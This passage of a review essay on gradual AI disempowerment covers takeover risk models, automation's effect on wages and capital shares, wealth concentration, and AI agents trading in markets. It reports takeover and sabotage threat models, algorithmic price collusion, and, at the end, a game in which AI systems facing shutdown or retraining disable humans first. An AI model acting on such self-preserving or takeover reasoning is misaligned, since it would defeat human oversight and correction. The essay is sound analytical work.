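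Kulveit and colleagues consider extreme relative disempowerment an enormous loss of human potential even if nobody's standard of living fell, because humanity could no longer direct resources towards its own ends.

Permanent, worldwide absolute disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe on almost any definition. Unlike relative disempowerment, it has a threshold, because people need a certain amount of food and water to survive. A shrinking share of a growing economy does no physical harm as long as people can still buy enough of both, but once they can only just do so, a small further fall is fatal.

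### Small disruptions and a final trigger

A year earlier, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024) made a related distinction between decisive and accumulative risks in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*. A decisive risk comes from an abrupt, large-scale event, such as the actions of a misaligned superintelligence. An accumulative risk comes from many smaller disruptions that weaken society's resilience until a triggering event causes a collapse from which it can't recover. Kasirzadeh argues against the conventional view that an existential catastrophe must be a single decisive event.

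In the accumulative kind, gradual erosion can lead to sudden collapse, as an invented example shows. Suppose a society can survive any shock smaller than its resilience, which starts at 100 and falls by 4 a year. A shock of size 50 does only temporary damage in year 10, when resilience is 60, but destroys the society in year 15, when resilience is 40.

In Kasirzadeh's own scenario, set in 2040, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control over 70% of the world's wealth. Fake videos and targeted propaganda have destroyed public trust, and governments watch their citizens constantly. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts the power on three continents. Markets crash and riots break out. Governments can't organise a joint response because each has a crisis at home, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

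In Kasirzadeh's scenario, people would see more and more things go wrong beforehand. In the gradual disempowerment scenario of Kulveit and colleagues, no collapse is necessary, and most things may seem to go well, with high growth, low crime and efficient public services. An observer who looked only for growing disorder would miss it.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that earlier civilisations collapsed without ending humanity, and replies that today's world is much more closely connected, so a local crisis can quickly become global, as COVID-19 did. This explains how a collapse could spread everywhere. But the world recovered from COVID-19, and the reply doesn't explain why the survivors of a collapse could never rebuild, which the definition requires.

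Another objection is that nobody could track so many interacting problems. Kasirzadeh answers that this complexity is a reason to monitor them. The monitoring would be done by a network of bodies that each watch one sector and share their data, much as financial regulators watch for threats to the whole banking system. On this view, work on ordinary social harms can reduce existential risk, so a supporter of Maxipok could favour it too.

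### A growth model in which AI takes control

In *The Economics of p(doom)*, the economists Growiec and Prettner (2025) model what might follow once people have handed over control. They expect a handover partly because of the competitive pressure that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

In the model, production needs hardware, which performs physical actions, and software, which supplies the information that directs them. Human thinking counts as software. As long as some decisions require people, the supply of human thinking limits how much additional machines can raise output. Once AI can make every decision, more computers provide both more hardware and more software, and output grows in proportion to capital. Growiec and Prettner assume growth of 1.75% a year if people stay in charge, and think 20% to 30% plausible if AI takes over. At 1.75% the economy doubles in about 40 years, and at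 25% in about three.

Four probabilities determine the chance of disaster. Transformative AI, which can do every economically valuable task better than people, arrives with probability p₁. If it arrives, it takes over with probability p₂. If it takes over, its goals conflict with human flourishing from the start with probability p₃. If its goals are good at first, p₄ is the probability that it can't correct them as circumstances change. Then:

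**p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄**

With invented values of 0.8, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.25, each term is 0.08 and the total risk is 16%. Half of that risk comes from AI that started out well aligned. The same values give a 24% chance of a takeover that brings lasting abundance, and a 60% chance that AI never takes over and people remain in control of an economy that grows more slowly.

Disaster can happen in five ways. The AI may not care about people at all. It may fail to provide something they need, such as fresh water, or produce something lethal, such as a new addictive drug. It may ignore side effects of growth that slowly become more dangerous. Or it may stop working and leave people unable to run the machines that keep them alive.

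Growing side effects are the closest of these to a gradual catastrophe. In this version, the risk of extinction at each moment rises with the logarithm of consumption. If consumption starts at the minimum that people need to survive, humanity's expected remaining lifespan is

**√(π / 2εg)**

where g is the growth rate and ε measures how strongly consumption raises the risk. If ε is 0.001, the expected lifespan is about 177 years at 5% growth and 89 years at 20%. Growing four times as fast halves it.

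Growiec and Prettner then ask how much risk a planner acting for humanity would accept in return for faster growth. The answer depends almost entirely on how quickly extra consumption stops making people better off. With growth of 30% and a discount rate of 3% a year, a planner for whom wellbeing rises with the logarithm of consumption would accept a 45% chance of immediate extinction. At a level of risk aversion they find more realistic, wellbeing has a ceiling, and the planner would accept a chance of only about 1 in 100,000. But even the first planner would give up 87.5% of consumption every year to remove a 10% risk of immediate extinction, so Growiec and Prettner conclude that the world spends far too little on AI safety.

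The model is a poor guide to the very long run because it discounts future welfare. At 3% a year, wellbeing 379 years from now counts for roughly a hundred-thousandth as much as wellbeing today. The cautious planner would therefore accept certain extinction if it were at least 379 years away. Ord does not discount future welfare and would reject this.

It also doesn't show that a gradual loss of control among many actors must be permanent. Growiec and Prettner expect one AI to outgrow its rivals and become a singleton, and they treat its takeover as irreversible. Most of their outcomes after a takeover are either abundance or extinction, as Dichotomy would suggest. But they add that even an AI devoted to human welfare could create very different worlds. An AI that maximised total welfare might create an enormous population of people with lives barely worth living. An AI that maximised average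 welfare might keep the population small, and one that cared only about the worst off would make everyone equal.

### Does power depend on being useful?

The best available evidence for implicit alignment comes from rentier states, whose governments rely largely on income such as oil revenue. Kulveit and colleagues point out that such governments depend less on their citizens. People who pay little tax take less part in politics, and rulers can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite.

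The comparison supports the direction of the argument but is weaker evidence of how large the effect would be. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that good institutions can outlast a government's need for its citizens' taxes. But Norway still needs its citizens as workers, officials and soldiers. Full automation would remove those needs too, so the danger may be greater than even the worst rentier state suggests.

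Retired people are another imperfect test. They do little paid work, yet democratic governments spend heavily on them, partly because they vote. But they are also the parents of workers, who expect to retire one day themselves. No society has ever consisted entirely of people whose work was worthless. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge this when they say that we have never seen what happens without implicit alignment.

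*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critic's rough notes, disputes the economic step of the argument. If wages disappear and AI systems earn nothing, all the income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. If AI systems do earn wages, competition among copies may push those wages down to the cost of running the copies, as in Hanson's economy, and governments can tax whatever is left. Human owners would still decide what most companies produced, and as consumers they could reward culture that was good for them.

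Like Shulman, the critic thinks that honest AI advisers would keep the few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies from making disastrous mistakes. The critic agrees that most people could lose their influence, but expects it to pass to a small elite. The critic guesses that a world in which everyone loses power despite well-aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

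Others are much more worried. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, considers gradual disempowerment the default outcome even if AI does what its users and developers want, because people will keep voluntarily handing it more power. Critch, in a 2024 post that Kulveit and colleagues quote, gave a 50% chance that humanity will gradually cede control to AI and die out as a result. These numbers are personal judgements that no model or data set supports.

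If the critic is right, the future depends on what the remaining owners and officials want. As with the dictator in MacAskill and Assadi's example, the outcome could be anything from dreadful to excellent. Everyone else's loss of influence would lastingly change who holds power, but it would be an existential catastrophe only if the elite used its power badly enough.

The critic also doubts that handing decisions to AI is bad in itself, because people can be selfish and incompetent, and aligned AI might get them more of what they want. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking the share of GDP that AI generates and the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI makes. Both measures would rise whether AI was helping people or displacing them, and Kulveit and colleagues list how to distinguish these cases as an open research question.

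### Would people notice in time?

A slow process, unlike a sudden takeover or coup, gives people time to understand it and respond. The critic therefore suggests leaving most of the work for later, when the problem will be clearer and better AI can help.

But the critic also describes a version of the argument in which the extra time does not help. About twenty companies develop advanced AI, and hundreds more adapt it for customers. The systems don't seek power, but they are not quite aligned either. People who let them spend resources on worthless projects gain an advantage over their neighbours, although humanity as a whole loses. These people then adopt beliefs that justify this, such as that AI systems have a right to their own projects or that the distant future doesn't matter. They also prefer AI that plays down the danger. A minority invests carefully and wants the truth, but it shrinks.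 Voters have the information they need but do not want to act on it.

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, using software that summarised the conversations without showing the researchers the text. They looked for what they call situational disempowerment, where a conversation could give users false beliefs, replace their moral judgements with the AI's, or lead them to act against their own values. In one pattern, users asked for complete romantic messages over 50 to 100 or more exchanges and appeared to send them word for word.

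Severe cases were rare. The most common type, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations, though that could still mean tens of thousands of cases in every 100 million. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, moderate or severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, particularly after May 2025. Sharma and colleagues don't know why, and the kind of people who submit ratings may have changed.

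Users also rated the potentially disempowering conversations more positively than average. This fits the critic's scenario, because a company that trains its AI to please users could make the problem worse without either side objecting. But Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for harm, since they usually couldn't see what users did afterwards. They also studied individuals rather than institutions, and a country where such conversations are rare could still let AI run its ministries.

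They suggest one way the two could be connected. Before AI competes with people on its own, teams of people and AI will compete with people working without AI. If the teams win because they are faster, but the AI's values shape their work more than the people's do, the economy and culture could drift while people still appear to be in charge.

Other researchers are trying to define loss of influence mathematically. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) measures influence by how well a person's actions predict what happens next. Suppose a bystander is equally likely to choose the left or the right door. She has one bit of influence if her choice always determines which of two rooms she enters, and none if an assistant serving somebody else picks the room regardless. She may still end up in either room, so a measure that only counted the rooms she could reach would miss the loss.

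*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) models one person who takes advice from an AI. Its index is the value she could have achieved alone, judged by her original goals, minus the value she can expect with the advice. If she could have achieved 60 alone and can expect 40 with advice, the index is 20. If the advice raises the value to 75, the index is −15, even if she can now secure much less by her own choices and depends on the adviser's good will. The paper also tracks how much she can secure by her own choices, which falls in the model as the adviser's influence grows. It leaves out the possibility that advice changes her goals, as happens to voters in the critic's scenario.

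Neither measure yet covers an economy or a state. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that people might not detect a subtle loss of control until they had ceded their authority. It also says researchers still need a formal framework that defines gradual disempowerment, even for military AI alone. Without such a framework, nobody can tell how close a society is to a point of no return.

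### Could people take control back?

Kulveit and colleagues call the loss of human influence "effectively irreversible". Past terrible regimes needed human support and eventually collapsed if they failed to meet basic human needs. A state that ran on AI would not depend on people in this way. It could stop a revolt before it started, and after a generation of disinvestment in people, few would have the skills to replace the machines.

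The critic thinks the process is more likely to end either with AI that serves people or with an AI takeover. Gradual disempowerment is a distinct danger only if AI is somewhat misaligned but not hostile, and this condition may not last, because developers will ask millions of very fast AI systems to work on alignment. If the systems are aligned well enough to make progress, each generation will improve the next until AI serves people well. If they are badly misaligned, they may sabotage the work, which creates the danger of a takeover. The critic admits that AI could remain between these two states, for instance if people solved the technical problem of alignment but chose not to build truthful AI.

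This would produce something like Dichotomy in how well AI serves the people who direct it. It would leave open who those people are and how power is spread among them.

Control could also be hard to recover from obedient AI. Suppose a country's leaders want people to make the important decisions again, and their AI systems would comply. If this cuts the country's growth from 20% a year to 2% while its rivals carry on as before, after twenty years its economy will be about 1/26 the size it would otherwise have been. Few governments would accept that unless their rivals slowed down too. Kulveit and colleagues expect limits on AI to serve mostly as stopgaps, since the countries that gave up the least human control would also become the weakest. Even with perfectly obedient AI, the loss of human control could therefore be permanent if states can't reach and enforce an agreement to slow down.

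## Who owns the machines: capital, wages and inherited shares

One critic of *Gradual Disempowerment* pointed out that people would still own the machines. This leaves open how many people would own them, and whether each owner's initial share would still matter centuries later.

### Why capital's share could approach one

Capital means everything productive except labour, such as tools, chips and factories. Economists often describe how it combines with labour by using a constant-elasticity production function:

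**Y = (aKʳ + (1 − a)Lʳ)^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1)/σ**

Y is output, K is capital, L is labour, and a is a weight between 0 and 1. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how readily firms swap workers for machines. If wages rise by 1% relative to the cost of machines, firms use about σ% more machines per worker. When each input earns what its last unit adds to output, the ratio of capital's income to labour's income is:

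**a/(1 − a) × (K/L)ʳ**

If σ is below 1, r is negative, and adding machines lowers capital's share of income. Extra machines are of little use without more workers to operate them, so their owners lose more from the fall in rental price than they gain from having more machines to rent out. If σ is above 1, r is positive, and capital's share rises as machines accumulate, approaching one if capital per worker grows without limit.

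The table shows an invented economy with one worker, σ = 2 and a = 0.4.

| Capital | Output | Wage | Capital share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.6 | 40% |
| 100 | 21 | 2.8 | 87% |
| 10,000 | 1,648 | 24 | 98.5% |

The worker's wage rises 40-fold while their share of income falls from 60% to 1.5%. So labour's share can shrink almost to nothing without anyone's wage falling.

σ seems to have been below 1 in the past. Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found little sign that capital substitutes easily for labour in the United States. Capital has grown enormously since the Industrial Revolution, but labour-saving inventions have made each worker more productive at about the same pace, so the shares of income going to capital and labour have stayed fairly steady. Trammell, an economist, and Patel, a podcaster, expect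 this pattern to end once robots and computers can do any job.

In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, Albrecht (2026) accepts that σ might rise above 1 but points out that this determines only the direction in which capital's share moves. The share approaches 100% only if capital keeps growing faster than labour forever, and people stop adding capital when the return no longer covers depreciation and their impatience.

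In the example above, an extra unit of capital adds 0.40 to yearly output at first. This falls as capital accumulates, but never below 0.16. If machines lose 5% of their value a year and savers want a 3% yearly return for waiting, an extra machine has to add only 8% of its price to yearly output, so it is always worth buying and capital's share of income approaches 100%. If machines lose 30% a year, an extra machine has to add 33%. Savers then stop adding capital once it has doubled, and its share settles at about 48%.

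Albrecht thinks 30% is plausible for the most advanced AI hardware because each year's chips make the last year's obsolete. Fast progress makes machines better substitutes for workers, but it also makes them lose value faster. However, an obsolete chip still computes as much as it did when it was new, and a replacement that does the same work is cheaper. Trammell said in a 2026 interview with Patel that the number of robots could grow very fast while their price fell even faster. Albrecht himself lists cheaper replacement among the things that would keep capital growing. He may be right that capital's share of income would stop at 70% or 80%, but most income would still go to the owners of capital.

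### Wages on the way to full automation

A single σ for the whole economy does not show which tasks machines can do. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, which inspired the simulation in *Gradual Disempowerment*, Korinek and Suh (2024) divide all work into tiny tasks that differ in complexity. They suggest measuring a task's complexity by the computing power a machine needs to do it. In their model, machines can do every task below a certain complexity, and that limit rises over time. The tasks complement one another, so doing more of one does not make up for a shortage of another.

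Suppose there is one worker and nine units of capital, each unit does as much as the worker on any task it can handle, and σ between tasks is 0.5. Their model then gives these results:

| Tasks machines can do | Output | Wage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| 50% | 3.6 | 3.2 |
| 70% | 6.9 | 4.3 |
| 80% | 9 | 3.2 |
| 90% or more | 10 | 1 |

Automation raises wages at first because machines take over some of the work and workers can concentrate on the rest. Later, too little work is left for them. Once 90% of the work is automated, workers are no longer scarce, and each earns only what one more unit of capital would.

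The turning point comes when the share of tasks machines can do reaches K/(K + L), which is 90% here. With 99 units of capital, it would come at 99%, and the wage at 90% automation would be about 30 instead of 1. Korinek and Suh therefore describe a race between automation and the accumulation of capital. If machines can do every task, however, more capital no longer raises the wage. With 99 units, output is 100 and the worker still earns 1.

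Whether wages eventually collapse depends on how complex human tasks can get and how many very complex ones there are. If human tasks have a maximum complexity, as the finite capacity of the brain suggests, machines eventually reach it and wages collapse. If there is no maximum, wages can rise forever as long as enough very complex tasks remain. If too few remain, wages eventually collapse even though machines never take over every task.

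Korinek and Suh simulate four scenarios. In the first, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year, and output and wages grow much as they have for a century. In the second and third, machines can do every task within 20 years and within 5 years, respectively. Growth is up to ten times faster, but wages collapse. The fourth begins with a burst of automation, perhaps of office work, followed by slower automation of harder tasks. Wages collapse but recover once enough capital has accumulated to make workers scarce again, so a fall in wages can be temporary.

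Societies could also reserve some jobs for people, such as those of priests and judges, which Korinek and Suh call "nostalgic jobs". With enough of these jobs, wages can keep rising even when machines could do all the work. Slowing automation would also benefit workers, but society would give up a growing fraction of output. But a shortage of something in fixed supply, such as minerals, could stop growth and lower wages. Average wages may also be misleading, because if some people's skills are harder to automate than others', a shrinking group of superstars could earn more and more while most workers lose out.

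Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, reaches a similar result without assuming that machines take every job. He divides work into bottleneck work, which is essential for growth, and supplementary work, which is not. As computing power expands, computers take over all the bottleneck work but may leave some of the supplementary work to people. Fortune (2026) reported, as good news of a kind, that most jobs might survive because they are not important enough to automate.

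Labour's share of income would shrink even if people kept their jobs. In slides for the same work, titled *We Wont Be Missed*, Restrepo adds the human work on a task to the computing power devoted to it, counting each unit of human work as α units of computing. Nobody will pay much more for a unit of human work than those α units are worth, so wages converge on that amount. Suppose replacing all human work would take 1 unit of computing power. If computers supply another 99 units, people earn 1% of income, and if they supply 9,999, people earn 0.01%. The wage itself could be high or low. In Hanson's economy, copying pushes it down to the cost of running a worker, whereas Restrepo ties it to what the computing power could be worth in other uses.

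### What labour markets show so far

Capital's share of income in rich countries has historically been between 20% and 40%. Trammell and Patel report that it has recently risen, to as much as 44% in American business outside farming. It is unclear how much of this rise is due to machines. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) cites the economist Matthew Rognlie, who attributes much of the measured rise to housing and to firms' markups over cost. Alex Imas, who directs research on the economics of AGI at Google DeepMind, told Patel that accounting rules have also changed, and that by one calculation using constant rules, labour's share has not fallen.

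There was also little sign of mass displacement of workers by mid-2026. Imas cited analysis by Yale's Budget Lab in which one has to "squint" to see any effect of AI on employment. Jobs for junior software developers were still growing, though more slowly than before, and demand for senior developers had if anything increased. The share of Americans of prime working age who had jobs was close to its record, set in 2000.

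These figures are evidence against the claim that AI has already replaced large numbers of workers, but they are little help in predicting later stages. In the example based on Korinek and Suh's model, wages rise until machines can do about 70% of tasks, so both optimists and pessimists should expect healthy wages today. Imas thinks most of the data needed to tell the scenarios apart don't exist. For instance, nobody has measured how much extra people would pay to have a human doctor deliver a diagnosis after a machine has done the rest of the work.

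### Two owners, one slightly more patient

In *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), the economist Thomas Piketty argued that inequality tends to grow without limit because rich people save more and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past, because returns fell and wages rose as rich people accumulated capital, which limited the inequality their saving could cause. Full automation would remove this limit. Without strong redistribution, they expect "approximately everything" to end up with the people who are richest at the transition, or their heirs, especially those who save the most and invest for the very long run.

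Income and wealth would already be unequal at the start. The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0, when everyone has the same amount, to 1, when one person has everything. In the United States it is about 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. The richest 1% of households hold 54% of the public shares that households own, and the poorest half hold 1%. About half the wealth of poorer Americans is in property, mostly their own homes, and a cheap house doesn't help build robots. Trammell and Patel think the Gini coefficient for income might settle at around 0.95 if everyone saved the same fraction and earned the same return after full automation. The highest recorded in any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

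If owners save different fractions of their returns, the ratio of their wealth keeps changing. Suppose two owners, Ada and Ben, start with equal wealth and both earn 10% a year. Ada reinvests everything, while Ben spends a fifth of his returns, so her wealth grows by 10% a year and his by 8%. After t years, Ada has (1.10/1.08)ᵗ times as much as Ben.

| Years | Ada's wealth, as a multiple of the start | Ben's wealth, as a multiple of the start | Ada's share of the total |
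|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 50 | 117 | 47 | 71% |
| 100 | 13,800 | 2,200 | 86% |
| 200 | 190 million | 4.8 million | 97.5% |

Ada's share never rises by as much as half a percentage point in a year, and Ben gets richer every year, so he may never have an obvious reason to object. Yet after two centuries she controls nearly everything. Faster growth shortens the process, so if both earned 30% and kept the same habits, Ada would hold 91% after 50 years.

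If Ada had started with only 1% of the total, she would still have caught up with Ben after about 250 years. The initial division of wealth would have delayed the outcome but not changed it, because the difference in patience lasts. If the two saved equally and earned equal returns, their initial division of wealth would last forever, the kind of lasting early difference Beckstead was looking for.

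In practice, owners also earn different returns. Piketty found that the largest American university endowments earned more than smaller ones, probably because they could hire better managers and reach more opportunities. The fastest-growing firms are often private, and ordinary savers can't easily buy into them. Private firms' share of American corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19% now, according to Trammell and Patel. If large fortunes earn higher returns because of their size, starting rich has a lasting effect even among equally patient people. But Trammell doubts that the barrier to investing in private firms will keep growing. He told Patel that investing in the whole economy has generally become easier, and that AI might reduce the cost of listing a firm on the stock market.

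Attitudes to risk also affect who ends up owning capital. Suppose an investment is equally likely each year to triple or to lose 80% of its value. Its average return is 60%, but an owner who puts everything into it has only 60% of the original sum left after one good year and one bad one. Investors who follow the Kelly rule avoid this long-run decline by choosing the investments that maximise the expected logarithm of their wealth. If everyone saves the same fraction and has the same opportunities, people who roughly follow the rule will almost certainly end up owning nearly everything.

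Similar arithmetic applies to countries. Poor countries have been able to catch up by importing equipment and methods that make their workers more productive. If workers no longer matter, poor countries can't catch up this way, and income per person depends mainly on how much capital each country already has. Natural resources would help some countries, but they account for only about 5% of world income. Trammell therefore advises poorer countries to buy shares in the world's AI industries soon, through a national fund or by subsidising their citizens' purchases.

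### Heirs, gifts and human company

Most great fortunes of the past have not grown like Ada's, because somebody spent them. A single spree makes little difference in the long run. If one heir spent half the fortune, it would regain its former size relative to Ben's in about 38 years. But if her heirs spent about 42% of it in every thirty-year generation, their advantage would disappear. Regular gifts to charity could have the same effect if the charities spent the money, but a foundation that spent slowly would become another patient owner.

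Trammell and Patel think these interruptions could become rarer. People who live much longer would pass on their wealth less often, and they could use trusts, perhaps with AI managers, to stop their heirs from spending it. In an economy without wages, an heir who spent everything couldn't earn it back.

Dividing a fortune among children, by contrast, spreads control over more people without returning any of it to the other family. If every generation of Ada's family had two children and every generation of Ben's had one, perhaps no one person would end up with much more than the rest, but Ada's descendants would still hold 97.5% between them after 200 years.

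In the interview with Patel, Imas also suggested that rich people may want things only other people can provide. In one of his experiments, participants used their own money to bid for an art print. When they believed it was the only copy, they valued it much more if a person had made it than if AI had. If there were 500 copies, the value of the human print fell sharply, but the value of the AI print did not change. People seem to pay for a connection with someone, and machines can't increase the supply of human attention. If owners soon have all the machine-made goods they want, they may spend a growing part of their income on teachers, carers and performers, and labour could keep a large share of income.

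The first of Trammell's two replies is that machines keep producing new kinds of goods. A Mongolian economist centuries ago might have predicted that once people had enough yurts and yoghurt, they would spend the rest of their money on singers. People found other things to buy, and singers still receive a negligible share of spending.

His second reply is that people who never tire of machine-made goods eventually own most of the wealth, because they have more reason to save, and so save more, than people who do tire of them. If Ben employs people and Ada doesn't, the share of wealth held by people who want human company falls from half to 2.5% in 200 years. Imas answered that few people want wealth for its own sake, and that the great industrialists gave much of theirs away. But he conceded that if wealth is concentrated enough, a few exceptions could decide the outcome.

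### Could a tax hold the shares apart?

Trammell and Patel propose a global tax on capital at rates that rise steeply with wealth. They would tax large inheritances especially heavily and subsidise small ones. They argue that inheritance taxes should discourage less saving, because people care less about money they leave behind than about money they will spend.

Even a modest wealth tax would limit the gap between the two owners' shares. If the government took about 1.8% of Ada's wealth each year and nothing from Ben's, their shares would stop changing. If it taxed both at 2% and divided the revenue equally between them, Ada's share would never rise above about 69%. Both figures assume that Ada and Ben don't change their behavior in response to the tax and that they invest any payments they receive.

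Albrecht expects savers to respond to a tax on capital. If they insist on 5% after tax and the government takes half of capital's income, machines must earn 10% before tax. Firms then buy fewer machines, which lowers wages as long as the economy still needs workers. He sees a tension in the proposal because capital that can multiply quickly and move anywhere makes inequality rise sharply, but it is also the kind that most easily escapes a tax.

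This objection to taxing capital is serious while wages still provide a large part of income, but it is weaker near full automation. Suppose wages are 1.5% of national income, and a 10% tax on capital income goes to people who own nothing. Even if the tax halved the economy, they would receive more than three times their previous wages. The tax does more harm by slowing growth, which depends on saving once machines can build more machines, as Trammell and Patel acknowledge. If it cut growth from 10% to 9% a year, the economy after 200 years would be only about a sixth as large as it would have been. Korinek and Lockwood (2026) compare taxing autonomous AI systems to harvesting a resource that grows back, and find that the best rate depends on how much people discount the future.

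The economist Tom Holden objected that governments should tax spending and leave investment alone, because what matters is how much people consume. In a note added in January 2026, Trammell and Patel agreed that a flat tax on consumption, with the revenue paid back equally to everyone, would not discourage saving. But it would still allow one group to end up with all the capital. Ada, who reinvests everything, would never pay it. *Consumption Taxes and the Constitution* (2026), an American law review article, also doubts that taxes on consumption are a satisfactory answer to inequality. A consumption tax might give everyone a good income, but Trammell and Patel also want to spread control over resources, because ownership brings power.

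Capital can also leave the country. Suppose an investor with equal holdings in two countries starts putting all new investment in the one with lower taxes. At an annual return of 5%, that country would hold twice as much of her capital as the other after about a decade, but at 100% this would take only a year. Tax havens today stay small because they have few workers. In an automated economy, a haven might outgrow the countries that tried to punish it, so taxing capital would require an agreement that almost every state joined and kept.

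### How secure is the property?

All of this assumes that owners keep what they own. If there is a 1% chance each year that Ada loses her fortune to a revolution, a war or a government, she has only a 13% chance of keeping it for 200 years. Whether small differences in saving turn into lasting control therefore depends on how stable the legal order is.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dos Capital*, agrees that Trammell and Patel's conclusion follows from their premises but finds the premises absurd, including that property rights survive on any scale, that human owners still make sensible decisions when machines far outthink them, and that a government can collect its taxes. He also doubts that inequality would be the main problem there. He would be happy to have a thousand times his present wealth and never grow old while somebody else owned a galaxy, and he thinks a very small tax could provide this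 for everyone. But he accepts that great wealth can become political power. Even if everyone on Earth lived comfortably, the value of the long-run future would depend mostly on what Ada did with her 97.5%.

Trammell and Patel hope that democracy could survive the end of wages and keep redistribution possible. Voters would no longer be needed for production, but they might keep some power through their ability to cause damage. In a comment on the essay, a *Gradual Disempowerment* co-author replied that a biological weapon, for example, threatens humans much more than it threatens a state that runs on machines. Such a government would also have a reason to treat a large, free population as a danger.

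Mowshowitz's other main objection is to the assumption that the owners will be human. He expects that if AI systems could hold property, those set to maximise returns would do better than any person and end up with nearly all the capital, even if everyone respected human property rights.

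## Markets in which AI systems trade and hold property

No AI system owns anything today. The law treats AI systems as the property of the companies that built them, and anything the systems earn belongs to somebody else. For AI systems to end up owning most of the world's capital, as Mowshowitz fears, the law would have to change or break down. But they could become important traders much earlier, by buying, selling and negotiating for people.

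### Which economic results still hold

Economists usually model a trader as someone who pursues a goal as well as the available information allows. Developers optimise AI systems for objectives, so these models should fit them fairly well, and in several experiments language models chose much as a textbook trader would. But Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, warn against simply replacing people with AI in existing theory. Nobody can be sure which goals a system has learned, and small differences between human and AI behaviour can become large when many agents respond to one another.

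In economic theory, competitive markets are efficient, meaning that no rearrangement could make one person better off without making another worse off. AI agents that compare every price with almost no effort should bring real markets closer to this ideal. But this efficiency concerns human welfare only if the agents buy what people want. If 10,000 shopping agents each misjudge what their owners would pay by $1, at random in either direction, the errors mostly cancel and the average error is about one cent. But if the agents are copies of one model with the same bias, the average error is $1, and prices no longer reflect what people want.

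The result can fail much more badly if machines also make machines. Hadfield and Koh describe a model by the economists Ely and Szentes in which AI can produce either goods for people or copies of itself, and buyers can't perfectly distinguish normal machines from "mutants" that copy themselves faster. If each normal machine leaves one successor and each mutant leaves 1.01 on average, one mutant has about 21,000 descendants after 1,000 generations. In every stable outcome of the model, AI ends up producing only more AI, and human consumption falls to zero. This is much the same outcome as in Critch's production web, and it happens without anyone intending it.

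Firms stay below a certain size partly because people explain things slowly, dislike work and need supervision. AI agents can share what they learn almost instantly, and their designers can try to remove any reason to shirk. In a model by Chen, Elliott and Koh, a steady fall in the cost of coordination makes the economy switch suddenly from many specialised firms to a few large ones that operate in many industries. An economy that starts with many AI traders could therefore soon have only a few owners.

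Markets also depend on being able to identify who is trading. The Qin dynasty gave its subjects surnames to tax and conscript them, and a modern firm must register before it can sue or be sued. AI agents have no comparable legal identity. One solution is to register each agent to a person or company that answers for everything it does. But courts rarely hold people responsible for harm they could not foresee, and an owner who only told an agent to make a million dollars may not have foreseen the harm it caused. Hadfield and Koh describe the alternative of treating an agent like a corporation, which can go to court in its own name. The agent would then need assets that a court could seize, so governments might grant AI systems property for that purpose alone.

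### Agents that set prices and haggle

Experiments with simulated markets have shown that independent artificial agents that set prices repeatedly can learn to keep them above the competitive level. Calvano and colleagues found this in 2020, and Fish and colleagues found it with large language models in 2024. Hadfield and Koh cite both studies, along with evidence from German petrol stations, which began using pricing algorithms in 2017.

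An invented example shows why sellers might keep prices high without an agreement. Two sellers each earn $80 a week when both charge a high price and $50 when both charge the competitive price. A seller that undercuts the other earns $120 for one week, and then both earn $50 a week. The seller that undercut is ahead after two weeks, with $170 instead of $160, but behind after three, with $220 instead of $240. A patient seller therefore keeps charging the high price.

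Some researchers think that learning algorithms settle on high prices because they stop trying low ones too early, and forcing them to experiment more does bring prices down. If this explanation is right, better algorithms might compete harder. But they might collude more reliably if the algorithms keep prices high because they have learned that undercutting provokes retaliation.

Anthropic's *Project Deal*, published in 2026, was a one-week trial of a classifieds marketplace for real goods among employees in its San Francisco office, with Claude representing both buyers and sellers. According to ForkLog's *Anthropic tests an AI‑agent marketplace*, 69 employees took part, each with a budget of $100 in gift cards. Claude first interviewed them about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how they wanted their agents to negotiate. The agents then closed deals without human help.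 Afterwards, 46% of participants said they would pay for a similar service, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Ran Strange AI Marketplace With Agents Buying And Selling*.

The trial was partly meant to test whether stronger models would get better deals. In separate bargaining experiments, which Hadfield and Koh cite, Zhu and colleagues found that some AI agents got much better deals than others. If such differences persist, people who can afford better agents will gain a little on every trade.

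Second-hand goods are also an easy test of how well an agent represents somebody, because price and condition matter most, whereas choosing a business partner depends on many more qualities. Annie Liang has modelled a search in which AI "clones" of people look for matches among an unlimited number of others. When enough qualities matter, people in her model do better by meeting just two candidates in person than by relying on the clones' search, even if the clones' errors are small.

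These experiments provide little evidence about the long run. The employees' agents owned nothing, so they couldn't reinvest their profits and grow richer than the people they served. They also couldn't have gained by overthrowing the market, so a week of trading with gift cards can't show what agents would do if they could gain that way.

### A game in which both sides strike first

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein imagine AI systems that can plan strategically and whose goals differ from ours. Under present law, a company may delete or retrain such a system whenever it likes, with the state's backing, so the system has a reason to disable people first.

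The model is a two-player game between humans and AI. An attack by humans includes shutting a system down or changing its goals, and an attack by AI is anything that permanently stops people from pursuing their goals. In each cell below, the first number is the AI's payoff and the second is the humans'.

| | Humans attack | Humans hold back |
|---|---|---|
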